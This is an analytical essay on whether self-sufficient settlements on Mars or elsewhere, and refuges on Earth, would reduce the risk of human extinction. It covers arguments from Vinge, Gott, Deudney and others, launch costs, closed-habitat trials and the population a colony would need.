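Vinge called self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth "humanity's best hope for long-term survival". With such settlements, some people would survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, but Vinge put at least as much emphasis on knowledge. He listed questions that nobody can answer, such as how dangerous mutually assured destruction really is and how close technology is to giving "irritable individuals the power to kill us all". People have only one history to learn from, and it includes no civilisation that destroyed itself completely.

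Vinge compared this to a person who wants to know which diet is dangerous. The person's own life provides too little evidence, and even their parents' lives don't help much. But the Framingham study, which has followed thousands of residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, could identify the causes of heart disease by comparing many lives. Vinge hoped that settlements would eventually spread to other stars and provide "dozens, hundreds, thousands of distinct human histories" that exchanged their experience by radio. He thought the radio technology of the 1980s would be good enough.

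If a policy destroys 1 per cent of the civilisations that follow it each century, a single world following it would probably notice nothing wrong, and would discover the danger only when it was too late. If 100 worlds follow it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails within a century, and the others can then abandon the policy. With two worlds, the chance is only 2 per cent. A settlement on Mars could therefore serve as a backup long before people learned much about extinction from it. They might learn about smaller disasters sooner, since these are more common and leave survivors who can describe them.

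The comparison with Framingham also has limits. Heart disease doesn't usually spread between the people in a medical study, but worlds in radio contact would copy one another's laws, software and mistakes. The more they shared, the less independent evidence they would provide. A dead civilisation would also have to leave a record that explained its death for others to learn from it.

Vinge expected space settlements to matter after a singularity as well, though in ways nobody could foresee. He did not offer them as an alternative to the singularity or a way to escape it. He also did not want to rely on the gentle experiments of his Golden Age scenario, because he saw no way to guarantee that humanity was in that scenario or that the experiments would not destroy civilisation.

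### Hawking, Gott and Rees

Stephen Hawking relied on accumulated risk alone. BBC News' *Hawking* reports that he told a questioner at the 2016 Reith Lectures that the chance of disaster in a given year may be quite low but becomes a near certainty over the next thousand or ten thousand years. By then, he said, people should have spread into space and to other stars. He did not expect self-sustaining colonies for at least a hundred years and urged great care in the meantime. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a year, it would add up to almost 10 per cent over a hundred years, and there would be no self-sustaining colony yet to reduce it.

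The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that the opportunity to settle space might be brief. He assumed that people usually observe a thing at an ordinary moment in its existence, not very near its beginning or end. There is then a 95 per cent chance that it will last for another one thirty-ninth to 39 times its present age. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) uses this formula to give humanity between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. Human spaceflight was 32 years old when he first applied the formula in 1993, so he gave it between ten months and 1,248 years more. Spaceflight could therefore easily end long before humanity does, leaving everyone stranded on Earth.

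Gott tested the formula on 313 world leaders who were in power on the day he published it. Its predictions had proved correct for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. This is good evidence that the formula works for a random item from a large group, but critics such as the physicist Carlton Caves object to using it where people know more about the case. Gott accepts that data on similar cases can give a narrower range, but says nobody has such data on other species' space programmes.

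His more specific estimate is much weaker. Everyone so far was born on the first planet people have lived on. Gott reasons that if your birthplace is not special, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of all the planets people will ever live on, and therefore an even chance that people will colonise at least one more. This ignores what engineers and biologists know about living on Mars. It also offers little support for hopes of settling thousands of worlds, since Gott used similar reasoning in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) to conclude that humanity is unlikely to colonise the Galaxy.

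Gott called colonies a life insurance policy and thought that even one might as much as double humanity's long-term survival prospects. That estimate is nearly right for very long periods. If two worlds each face an independent risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that at least one survives 10,000 years is 0.009 per cent, compared with 0.0045 per cent for Earth alone. The chance of surviving 1,000 years rises proportionally less, from 37 to 60 per cent. The average time until both worlds are dead is 1,500 years, compared with 1,000 for one world. A second world helps much more if survivors can resettle a dead one. If resettlement took 200 years on average, the average time until both were dead would rise to 4,000 years.

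Vinge named Hawking, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the astronomer Martin Rees as allies. Rees has since stressed his reservations. The Long Now Foundation's *Seminar Highlight* quotes him in January 2019 as saying it is "a dangerous delusion to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems". In the Science Museum's *The future of spaceflight*, he writes that adventurers may have set up a base on Mars by 2100, but that nobody should expect mass emigration. Nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as the Antarctic or the top of Everest, and he thinks coping with climate change would be far easier than making Mars habitable. The National's *Elon Musk's plans to colonise Mars a distraction* reports that he rejects the idea, which he attributes to Musk and Hawking, of millions of people moving to Mars to escape problems on Earth.

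Rees's objection is a strong one against emigration, but it bears only indirectly on settling space as insurance. A settlement could serve as a backup even if 99.99 per cent of people stayed on Earth, as long as the settlers could survive without help from Earth. His doubts would count against the backup too if a self-sufficient settlement needed more people than there were adventurers willing to go.

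### A calculation with two worlds

How much a second world helps depends on whether the same disaster can destroy both. Let p be the chance that a disaster confined to one world wipes out everyone there within a century, and s the chance that a disaster wipes out everyone everywhere. With n self-sufficient worlds whose local disasters are independent, the total risk of extinction is:

s + (1 − s)pⁿ

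The table compares two cases in which Earth alone faces almost the same total risk:

| | Mostly local risk | Mostly shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Local risk to each world, p | 10 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Shared risk, s | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Extinction risk with Earth alone | 11.8 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
| With two worlds | 3.0 per cent | 8.1 per cent |
| With three worlds | 2.1 per cent | 8.0 per cent |

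A second world removes about three-quarters of the risk in the left-hand column, but less than a third in the right-hand column. A third world removes little more in either case, because no number of settlements can reduce the total below the risk they all share. The money for a third world would be better spent on reducing that shared risk.

The settlement doesn't have to be as safe as Earth to reduce the total risk. If it had a 50 per cent chance of dying out by itself during the century, the total risk would still fall to 6.9 per cent on the left and 9.8 per cent on the right. These numbers are invented, and they assume the settlement is self-sufficient from the start of the century. If Hawking was right about timing, that would be the twenty-second century at the earliest.

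### Which disasters would spread

Nobody knows the true values of p and s, but it is possible to say which disasters would probably stay on one world:

| Disaster | Local or shared? |
|---|---|
| Asteroid impact or volcanic winter | Local |
| Nuclear war on Earth | Local, unless someone also attacks the settlement |
| Extreme climate change | Local |
| Natural pandemic | Mostly local, because most infections would show themselves during a voyage of several months |
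| Engineered pandemic | Local if the disease acts quickly; shared if it stays hidden for long or someone sends it deliberately |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | Shared, because it could travel by radio or spacecraft |
| War between worlds | Shared |
| Fault in a crop, chip or program that both worlds use | Shared |

The disasters most clearly confined to Earth are also unlikely to kill everyone. Natural events that could do so are rare, and Rodriguez thought extinction very unlikely even after a war that killed 90 per cent of humanity. A settlement might still help survivors on Earth by preserving knowledge and skills, but this is a smaller benefit than saving the species.

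In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, Mars offers little protection from the largest danger, and the right-hand column of the earlier table is the better guide.

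In a century without superhuman AI, engineered pandemics would be the largest of these four risks, and a settlement several months' travel from Earth could survive many such pandemics. The case for settlements is therefore stronger in the futures Vinge was discussing than in those where the singularity happens when predicted.

Distance between stars can also keep a disaster local, because even a slow-acting disease or a war fleet would take a very long time to reach another star. Vinge answered the objection that the stars are too far away by arguing that people could reach them over tens of thousands of years, even at fairly low speeds. But the protection of interstellar distance would come many centuries after the first settlement on Mars.

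### Why supplies from Earth defeat the purpose

If Earth's industry collapsed, an outpost that imported anything essential would survive only until its stocks ran out. Suppose a settlement needs 1,000 essential products, makes 990 of them, and keeps a ten-year supply of the rest. By one measure it is 99 per cent self-sufficient, but if deliveries stop for good, it has about ten years to learn to make the other ten. These would probably be the hardest to make, such as advanced chips and medicines, since settlers would have started with the easy ones.

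A settlement that depends on Earth is more fragile than Earth in one respect. If a war destroyed the factories that made its spare parts, people on Earth could survive by farming, but the settlers on Mars would run out of air and die, even though the settlement was meant as insurance against a disaster on Earth. In the two-world calculation, such a settlement fails whenever Earth does, so the total risk stays at 11.8 or 11.7 per cent.

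Large stocks could still carry settlers through a short interruption in deliveries from Earth. For example, soot from a nuclear war would darken the sky for about a decade, and an outpost with 15 years of supplies could wait that long. But Earth would have to resume deliveries soon afterwards, so the outpost would help least in the worst disasters, which would leave too few people and factories to supply it.

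An article in The Space Review applies this distinction to budgets. It argues that the survival of the species is a strong reason to eventually build colonies, which would have to support themselves and grow, but a questionable reason to pay for the missions likely in the next half-century. Those missions would create small, temporary outposts on a "fragile umbilical cord to Earth".

Gott wanted colonies to be self-sufficient because governments lose interest in exploration. Imperial China sent fleets as far as Africa in the fifteenth century and then stopped the voyages. A colony that could support itself would survive a budget cut as well as a war. Gott thought eight settlers might be enough to start one, and that with four children per couple they would have 8,000 descendants after 300 years. Biologists and engineers would have to judge whether so few people could survive and maintain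 their machines.

### Distraction, contamination and cheap launch

Critics often say that settling space distracts people from the damage they have done to Earth. Vinge replied in 2007 that this view was "beyond logical debate", and added a year later that anyone who trusted Mother Earth to be kind was ignoring twentieth-century science. Neither remark answers the objection, which is about priorities. A better answer is that space programmes take up little money. NASA's entire budget is about $25 billion a year, around 0.02 per cent of world output, and cancelling its programmes would do little for the climate. Supporters of settlement would find it much harder to show that it is a better use of money than cheaper ways to protect people on Earth, such as refuges and food reserves.

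The objection could also be that political leaders might take greater risks with Earth if they believed humanity had a spare planet. But nearly all of them would live on Earth, so a colony of a few thousand people would give them little personal comfort.

The philosopher Ian Stoner objects on other grounds. He argued in 2017 that people have a duty to preserve objects of scientific interest and should therefore leave Mars uncolonised, since settlers would disturb the evidence there. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, takes no position on whether that duty exists, but argues that other considerations would make it permissible to override it. This seems right if a colony would reduce the risk of extinction, but one that remained an outpost would contaminate Mars without providing that insurance.

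Vinge took one danger more seriously. He wrote that cheap access to space is "very close to having a WMD [weapons of mass destruction] capability" and conceded that there "may be some virtue" in the objection. He hoped the added danger would be small and temporary, and expected people to be much safer in the long run.

The danger depends on what the rockets carry. A tonne of material in low orbit has about as much energy as seven tonnes of TNT, so even a 100-tonne load could release at most about a twentieth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Rockets are more dangerous when they carry nuclear warheads or let someone change an asteroid's path. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across, striking at 20 kilometres a second, would release roughly 65 megatons, more than any bomb ever tested. Pushing such an asteroid towards Earth takes much the same skill as pushing it away.

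### Deudney and Torres on war between worlds

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest case against expansion into space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He starts with long-range missiles, which he counts as part of the history of spaceflight because they cross space on their way to their targets, though admirers of space exploration seldom mention them. These missiles cut the time for a nuclear attack from hours to about half an hour, which leaves governments less time to recognise a false alarm. He concludes that the use of space has made nuclear war more likely.

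His argument about settlements has several parts:

- *War.* Independent worlds would have no common government to keep the peace. Each could build weapons the other could not inspect, and those that controlled asteroids could threaten a whole planet.
- *Tyranny in the colonies.* Whoever controls the air supply of a sealed habitat can control everyone inside it, and dissenters cannot walk away.
- *Tyranny on Earth.* Fear of hostile colonies could lead people on Earth to accept a powerful and oppressive world government.
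- *Escape from restraint.* If governments on Earth agreed to ban a dangerous technology, someone could develop it elsewhere.

Deudney still supports uses of space that help people on Earth, such as satellites that monitor the environment and verify arms agreements. In a review of the book, Perkovich (2022) adds that accidents or fighting in orbit could set off a cascade of debris and collisions. He writes that without enforced rules, people would only repeat in space the problems they already have on Earth.

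The argument about missiles does not count directly against settlements, since countries built missiles without colonies and would keep them even if all plans for Mars ended. The argument about tyranny in the colonies is plausible, but an oppressive government on Mars would be a local disaster unless it conquered Earth or provoked a similar government there. War and escape from restraint are more serious problems for the insurance argument because they add to the shared risk.

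The philosopher Émile Torres reached a similar conclusion in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) by looking further ahead. People who settled different worlds would develop different cultures, technologies and perhaps bodies, until they became different species with little sympathy for one another. A central government could not keep order, because a reply from even the nearest star would take more than eight years. With very powerful weapons and no means of checking one another's intentions, each civilisation would have a reason to strike first. Torres therefore recommends delaying colonisation as long as possible.

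Distance would also make such wars harder to fight. An attack on another star would take at least decades, would gain the attacker almost nothing, and might leave survivors who could retaliate. Fear can still start a war that nobody gains from, so these deterrents make Torres's outcome less likely but do not rule it out. Distance offers much less protection within the solar system, where a voyage between Earth and Mars takes months.

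Vinge wanted settlements to have separate histories because people learn more from different experiences, but that separation is why Torres fears them. Settlements that stayed alike would be less likely to fight but would make the same mistakes.

A young colony would pose little military threat to Earth. It would become more dangerous as it acquired its own factories, energy and rockets. But it would also need these to survive without Earth, so its value as insurance would probably grow along with the danger.

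In the two-world calculation, if most risk is local, the second world would remain worthwhile unless it raised the shared risk from 2 per cent a century to about 11 per cent. If most risk is already shared, an increase from 8 to about 11.5 per cent would cancel the entire benefit. Deudney and Torres give reasons to expect an increase but no way to measure it, so their arguments are strongest against settlement in the second case, where a smaller increase would be enough.

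## Engineering and biological tests of self-sufficient settlement

Nobody has built a habitat, on Earth or in space, that could keep its occupants alive indefinitely and make its own replacement parts. Crews on the International Space Station depend on regular deliveries and return to Earth after several months. A settlement that could outlive Earth would need cheaper transport, better recycling, healthy children and enough people to maintain its industry.

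### Launch prices since 2007

Vinge considered getting from the ground to orbit the bottleneck. He wrote in 2007 that it cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, as it had in 1980, and urged people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut this at least tenfold. After about 60 per cent inflation since 2007, his target would now be roughly $800 to $1,600 per kilogram. High launch prices also make the cargo expensive, because engineers have to make everything compact and extremely reliable.

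The lowest launch price in common use is about $2,700 per kilogram, for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, compared with a historical average of $18,500. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) attributes both figures to NASA. The Falcon 9 figure understates the usual price because it divides the standard price by the most the rocket can lift. According to SpaceX's *Capabilities & Services* (2024), the rocket can lift that much only if the company discards it, but the standard price normally buys a flight that recovers the booster. New Space Economy gives the 2026 list price as $74 million. A Falcon 9 that recovers its booster has carried about 17.5 tonnes, which works out at $4,200 per kilogram. Customers who share a rocket pay $7,000 per kilogram, according to New Space Economy (2026), up from the $6,500 that Payload reported earlier.

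Allowing for inflation, a full Falcon 9 is therefore two to four times cheaper than the launches Vinge described. SpaceX's own costs are lower than its prices, but a tenfold cut is still a promise that depends on Starship, its much larger new rocket:

| Launch | Dollars per kilogram | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Falcon 9 | 7,000 | Price customers pay |
| Whole Falcon 9, booster saved | 4,200 | Price customers pay |
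| Starship without full reuse | About 1,000 | Analyst's estimate |
| Starship under one contract, if it lifts 100 tonnes | 900 | Agreed, not yet flown |
| Starship, from SpaceX's filing | 185 or less | Company target |
| Starship, most ambitious version | 10 to 100 | Company target |

The $1,000 estimate comes from the satellite analyst Tim Farrar, quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026). Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*, found the $90 million contract in the annual report of a company building a space station. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* explains that the lowest target assumes a $90 million vehicle can fly 100 times. Construction would then add $9 per kilogram to the price of a 100-tonne load, or $90 per kilogram if the vehicle lasted only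 ten flights.

### Starship's record

Starship has flown 15 times since 2023. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, when it released 26 satellites. On the next flight, in November, it released another 26, and the launch tower's arms caught the returning upper stage after about 22.5 hours, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX lost the booster in the Gulf of Mexico. TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) attributes the loss to a propellant problem and gives 16 December as the earliest date for the next flight, though SpaceX has not confirmed it.

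The catch was a major step because no company had recovered an upper stage this way before. But SpaceX has never flown an upper stage twice or recovered both stages from one flight. The two orbital loads weighed about 44 tonnes each, less than half the 100 tonnes Starship is designed to carry. At that weight, the $90 million contract would cost about $2,000 per kilogram, which misses Vinge's target.

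Travel beyond Earth orbit also requires Starship to refuel in space. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) points out that SpaceX has not demonstrated this. If a ship bound for Mars needs ten tanker flights, each kilogram costs at least 11 times as much to send there as to orbit. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that a self-sufficient city would need about a million tonnes of cargo. Sending it to Mars would cost about $2 trillion if launch to orbit costs $185 per kilogram, and $46 trillion at today's Falcon 9 price.

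### Prizes and purchase guarantees

Prizes were one of several ways Vinge suggested to make launches cheaper, but they achieved little in orbital flight. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, which a privately built spaceplane won in 2004, led to short tourist flights that never reached orbit. A $50 million prize for an orbital crew vehicle expired without a winner in 2010, as did Google's lunar prize in 2018.

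He also proposed "real economic prizes", in which a government or large company promises to buy a certain tonnage every year from anyone who meets a stated price. NASA had started something similar in 2006. It paid SpaceX in stages to develop a cargo service to the space station, and in December 2008 it added a $1.6 billion contract for deliveries. Space Odyssey Hub credits this contract with saving the company and funding Falcon 9. NASA set no target price per kilogram, so this was only a partial test of Vinge's idea. Still, a guaranteed customer clearly helped more than the prizes did. SpaceX later became its own largest customer by launching thousands of Starlink internet satellites.

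Vinge also wanted NASA to concentrate on basic research and leave rockets to others. NASA instead developed the Space Launch System for its Moon programme. NASA's inspector general put the cost of each rocket at $2.2 billion, or about $23,000 per kilogram to low orbit.

### Closed habitats

Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex of 1.3 hectares in Arizona, from September 1991 to September 1993. It contained farmland and small versions of a rainforest, a desert and an ocean. Oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 per cent of the air in 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil had turned oxygen into carbon dioxide, which the concrete walls absorbed before plants could recycle it. The crew grew most of their food but lost a lot of weight, and the pollinating insects died out. A second crew entered in 1994 and left after six months, during a dispute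 over management.

Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, is much smaller and simpler, with one cabin for living and two for plants. Two crews of four took turns inside for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. The researchers reported that the system regenerated all the oxygen and water and recycled about 98 per cent of its materials overall. Its electricity came from outside, and the crews did not have to make replacement lamps or pumps.

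The International Space Station has shown that recycling can work in orbit. In 2023 NASA announced that the station had recovered 98 per cent of the crew's water, including urine and sweat. It recovers at most about half of the oxygen from the carbon dioxide the crew exhale, because the process also makes methane, which the station vents into space. The spare parts and nearly all the food come from Earth.

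Settlers on Mars could tolerate some losses because they could draw replacements from the planet's ice and carbon dioxide atmosphere. An experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from that atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. The chemistry works, but a settlement would have to run it on a much larger scale and repair the machines itself. The longest of the sealed trials lasted two years, too short to reveal slow nutrient losses or faults that appear in 20-year-old equipment.

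### Radiation, low gravity and children

Radiation is the best understood of the health risks, thanks to measurements from the Curiosity rover. A traveller to Mars receives about 1.8 millisieverts a day, and a person on the surface about 0.65. NASA allows its astronauts 600 millisieverts over a career. After a six-month voyage, an unshielded settler would pass that limit in about 14 months on the surface. A few metres of soil over the habitat would greatly reduce the dose. The harm cosmic rays do over decades remains uncertain, because everyone who has travelled beyond low Earth orbit returned within two weeks.

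Low gravity is harder to assess. In weightlessness, some of an astronaut's bones can lose 1 per cent or more of their density every month, though exercise helps. Mars has 38 per cent of Earth's gravity and the Moon 17 per cent, and nobody knows whether either is enough to keep people healthy for life. The only human data on partial gravity come from 12 Apollo astronauts, who spent at most about three days on the Moon. Japanese researchers kept mice at lunar gravity in a centrifuge on the space station and found that their muscles did not shrink, but the type of muscle fibre still changed.

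Evidence on reproduction in space is fragmentary. Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored for nearly six years on the International Space Station produced healthy young on Earth. Mouse embryos have developed on the station for four days, and rats that spent part of their pregnancy in orbit have given birth after landing. When Soviet scientists put male and female rats together in orbit in 1979, no young resulted.

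No published study follows a mammal from conception to adulthood away from Earth. There are no data on human pregnancy, birth or childhood in lunar or Martian gravity, and centrifuge studies of adult mice cannot show how a child's skeleton would develop. *Mars Colonization* notes that settlers would have to have enough healthy children for immigration from Earth to become a secondary source of people. If low gravity prevented that, even the best-engineered settlement could not sustain itself beyond one lifetime.

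### How many people a settlement needs

The lowest population estimates rest on undemanding criteria. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulation in which 22 people were enough to start a Mars colony. The colony counted as viable if it kept at least ten members for 28 years, or recovered quickly after falling below that number. Twenty-eight years is about one generation, which is too short for inbreeding to matter.

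Genetic estimates look further ahead. In a population of constant size N that mates at random, the share of its original genetic variety that survives after t generations is about (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ:

| Population | Variety left after 500 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 98 | 90 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 5,000 | 99.8 per cent | 98 per cent |

These figures assume 25 years per generation. In Marin and Beluffi's simulations of a long interstellar voyage, 98 was the smallest starting crew that sufficed, with rules to prevent close relatives from having children. *Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey, who put the minimum for a colony at 5,000 people. Rapid population growth or a bank of frozen sperm and embryos would slow the loss of genetic variety, so a few hundred founders might be enough genetically.

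Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked how many people could do all the necessary work. He listed activities from farming to metal production and estimated how many hours each would take a lone settler in a Martian year. To get the hours per settler in a larger group, he divided these figures by a "sharing factor", nᵅ, where n is the number of settlers and α is higher for work that benefits everyone. For example, metal production would take a lone settler 5,640 hours, but with α at 0.6 it would take each of 110 settlers 336 hours.

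A lone settler would have to work about 58,700 hours in a year that has only 16,487. The work required of each person falls as the group grows, and Salotti found that it drops below the available time at 110 people.

That number is less exact than it looks. Salotti assumes that sleep, meals and hygiene take 41.7 per cent of everyone's time and that a quarter of the population is unproductive. This leaves 43.75 per cent of total time for work, but he uses 31.25 per cent, apparently because he took three-quarters of the 41.7 per cent instead of the remaining 58.3 per cent. With the values in his tables, the minimum population is about 250 using his figure and about 93 using the corrected one. Errors in his estimates of working time could matter even more, since he accepts that many of the industrial ones could be wrong by half or more.

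Salotti's settlers also live very simply. He assumes they can survive without computers or robots, even though they have to make spacesuits and solar cells, and he expects them to need centuries to build a modern society. His model shows how sharing reduces work, but it does not show that 110 people could preserve present-day technology.

### Making one computer chip

Martian sand contains plenty of silicon. To make a solar cell, settlers would have to separate the silicon from oxygen in a very hot furnace, purify it, grow crystals, slice them, add traces of other elements, and attach metal contacts. A cell made from rather impure silicon would still produce some electricity.

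A chip requires far purer silicon and a microscopic pattern in many layers. Workers coat a slice of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away the exposed parts and repeat. Advanced chips take more than 1,000 steps. The chemicals, lenses, valves and pumps come from the same fragile network of suppliers that chipmakers on Earth depend on.

Settlers could use simpler chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using technology comparable to that of the early 1970s. He bought the purified silicon and used second-hand equipment. He did not have to make either, which would be the hardest work for a Martian settlement. But a chip like this could control a pump, and a settlement designed around such chips would need much less industry.

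Modern chips are difficult to make on a small scale. Suppose that 10,000 settlers need ten new chips each per year. A standard silicon disc yields about 600 chips of one square centimetre, so the settlers would need about 170 discs a year. A large factory on Earth processes that many in roughly four hours. To produce this small output, the settlers would have to maintain nearly all the skills used in chipmaking on Earth, where TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people.

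Stockpiling chips is far easier. If each packaged chip weighs five grams, a century's supply weighs 50 tonnes, half of Starship's planned load. This could give settlers several generations to develop their own industry, provided the chips survived in storage. Estimates of how many people a self-sufficient settlement would need are guesses. Musk speaks of a million, while the science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining the technology of the time took at least 100 million.

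### What SpaceX, NASA and China plan

SpaceX is the only one of the three that wants a settlement able to outlive Earth. In its filing, it promises "species-level redundancy" and describes a Moon base as a stepping stone to a civilisation on Mars. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts Musk's talk of a "self-growing city on the Moon" with the company's formal risk warnings. Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, reports that these warnings also cover Moon and Mars settlements, which rely on unproven technologies. Companies have to list such risks, so the warnings don't show that SpaceX has given up. Its spending is better evidence of its priorities. In 2025 it invested $12.7 billion in AI facilities and equipment and $3.8 billion in its space business.

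NASA plans to practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land two astronauts on the Moon as soon as 2028. It then wants a base near the lunar south pole (KIOS, *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight*, 2026). China aims to land its first crew by 2030 (Cardenas and Donaldson, *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight*, 2025) and plans a research station with Russia in the 2030s. Both bases would depend on Earth but could test soil shielding and water extraction. A lunar settlement would be harder to feed than a Martian one. Salotti points out that lunar nights last about 14 days, so crops might need artificial light and the settlement might need more workers to supply the power.

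### The Weinersmiths' doubts

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith were enthusiastic about space settlement but became sceptical while writing *A City on Mars* (2023). They found almost no evidence on having children in space, little experience with closed habitats, and laws that could encourage conflict over the best sites. They recommend decades of research before sending a large group of settlers, rather than sending a few at a time.

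Robert Zubrin, an engineer who founded the Mars Society, is much more optimistic in *The New World on Mars* (2024). He expects a shortage of labour to make settlers unusually inventive and thinks they could pay for imports by licensing their inventions to people on Earth. That might finance a growing colony, but the income would vanish in the disaster that the colony is supposed to survive. Zubrin is right that some problems will appear only when people live on Mars. But researchers can answer much of the question about children by studying animals first, and I think the Weinersmiths are right to want that answer before anyone recruits families.

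### The order of the missing tests

The cheapest tests that could rule out a settlement should come first. The first three could run at the same time, while the later ones need people living on Mars:

1. *Breed mammals in lunar and Martian gravity.* Mice in an orbiting centrifuge could produce several generations within two years. If they failed, planners would have to consider rotating habitats in space, which could imitate Earth's gravity.
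2. *Run a sealed habitat on Earth for a decade.* The crew would have to grow all their food and make most of their spare parts. Work on this could start now, alongside the mouse experiments.
3. *Prove the transport.* SpaceX or a competitor would have to refuel ships in orbit, reuse them many times and land heavy cargo safely on Mars.
4. *Live off local materials.* A small adult crew would have to produce water, oxygen, food and fuel on Mars for years, with a return ship ready.
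5. *Raise children.* The first generation born there would have to grow up healthy and have healthy children of their own, which would take at least 40 years.
6. *Build the industry.* Settlers would have to make solar cells, medicines, pumps and simple chips, along with the machines that make them.
7. *Stop the deliveries.* Supply ships could wait nearby in case of failure. Salotti puts the life of vehicles, computers and robots at about ten years, so a two-year embargo would mostly test the size of the stores. The settlement would have to last 20 or 30 years, until its people were relying on machines they had built themselves.

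## Refuges, food reserves and archives on Earth

Safeguards on Earth could be ready decades before a self-sufficient settlement on Mars, and their users would not need to manufacture air or raise children in low gravity. The main proposals are refuges that keep a small group alive, emergency foods that could feed billions, and archives of seeds and knowledge. Vinge also proposed lengthening healthy lives, which is a different kind of safeguard.

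### What a refuge needs

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) recommends a site isolated enough to escape the disaster and secret enough that desperate outsiders won't find it. Enough people to repopulate the world should live there all the time, because a catastrophe may come without warning. They would need their own food supply, seeds, tools and books for rebuilding, and a way to monitor conditions outside so they know when to leave.

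Baum and colleagues' "gold standard" is a refuge underground, under water or in space that is completely independent of Earth's surface. Stored food takes up a lot of room, so they suggest making food chemically, which uses less energy than growing plants. An underground refuge would overheat unless pipes carried its waste heat into rock, groundwater or ice. This standard is as demanding as the one for a space habitat, and no sealed habitat has yet supported a crew for more than two years. A refuge against famine could be much simpler, because it could take air and water from outside.

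Basic food for a small refuge is cheap. One person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year, so at $250 a tonne, ten years' grain for 1,000 people would cost about $550,000. The occupants would need other foods to stay healthy, and the building and staff would cost far more.

### Beckstead's doubts

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, says a refuge makes the difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they help civilisation recover when nobody else could. If the chances of these were 10, 60 and 2 per cent, the refuge would make the difference in 0.12 per cent of cases.

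Beckstead thinks most disasters fail at least one of these conditions. Hostile AI could destroy a refuge as easily as a city. The damage from a nearby supernova or extreme climate change could outlast a refuge's supplies. Most other disasters would leave many survivors elsewhere, with far more food, tools and skills than a refuge would have. He finds only two cases in which a refuge's occupants might plausibly be the last people alive. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, which would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity, which nobody is known to have built.

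Some shelters already exist. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, with food for four and a half months, and American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Both could help people through the first weeks of a war, but not through a nuclear winter of about ten years.

Beckstead sees two possible benefits. If there were too little food for everyone, a hidden store could save some people when equal sharing or fighting would kill everyone. A refuge could also keep a well-organised group together while other survivors were scattered. But he suspects that preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or testing emergency foods, would do more good.

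His argument is persuasive against refuges as a general remedy, but weaker against building a few refuges for engineered pandemics, which Ord considers one of the largest risks of this century. Isolated peoples might preserve the species through such a pandemic, but a refuge could also protect engineers and doctors.

### Whole islands as refuges

An island nation could serve as a refuge that already has farms, hospitals and a government. Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island states as refuges from severe pandemics, using nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind, according to the study as quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa’s ark*.

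In a later study, Boyd and Wilson asked which islands could still feed themselves after the largest nuclear war in the famine simulations. They required at least 2,200 kilocalories per person a day:

| Island nation | Normal production, kilocalories per person a day | In the nuclear winter | People it could feed beyond its own population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
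| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | None; 44 million short |

These figures are preliminary, and some changed slightly in the published paper. Boyd and Wilson also ranked islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, social cohesion and health security, and averaged the rankings. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again ranked highest. A simple average gives internet use as much weight as food, so the order matters less than each island's strengths and weaknesses.

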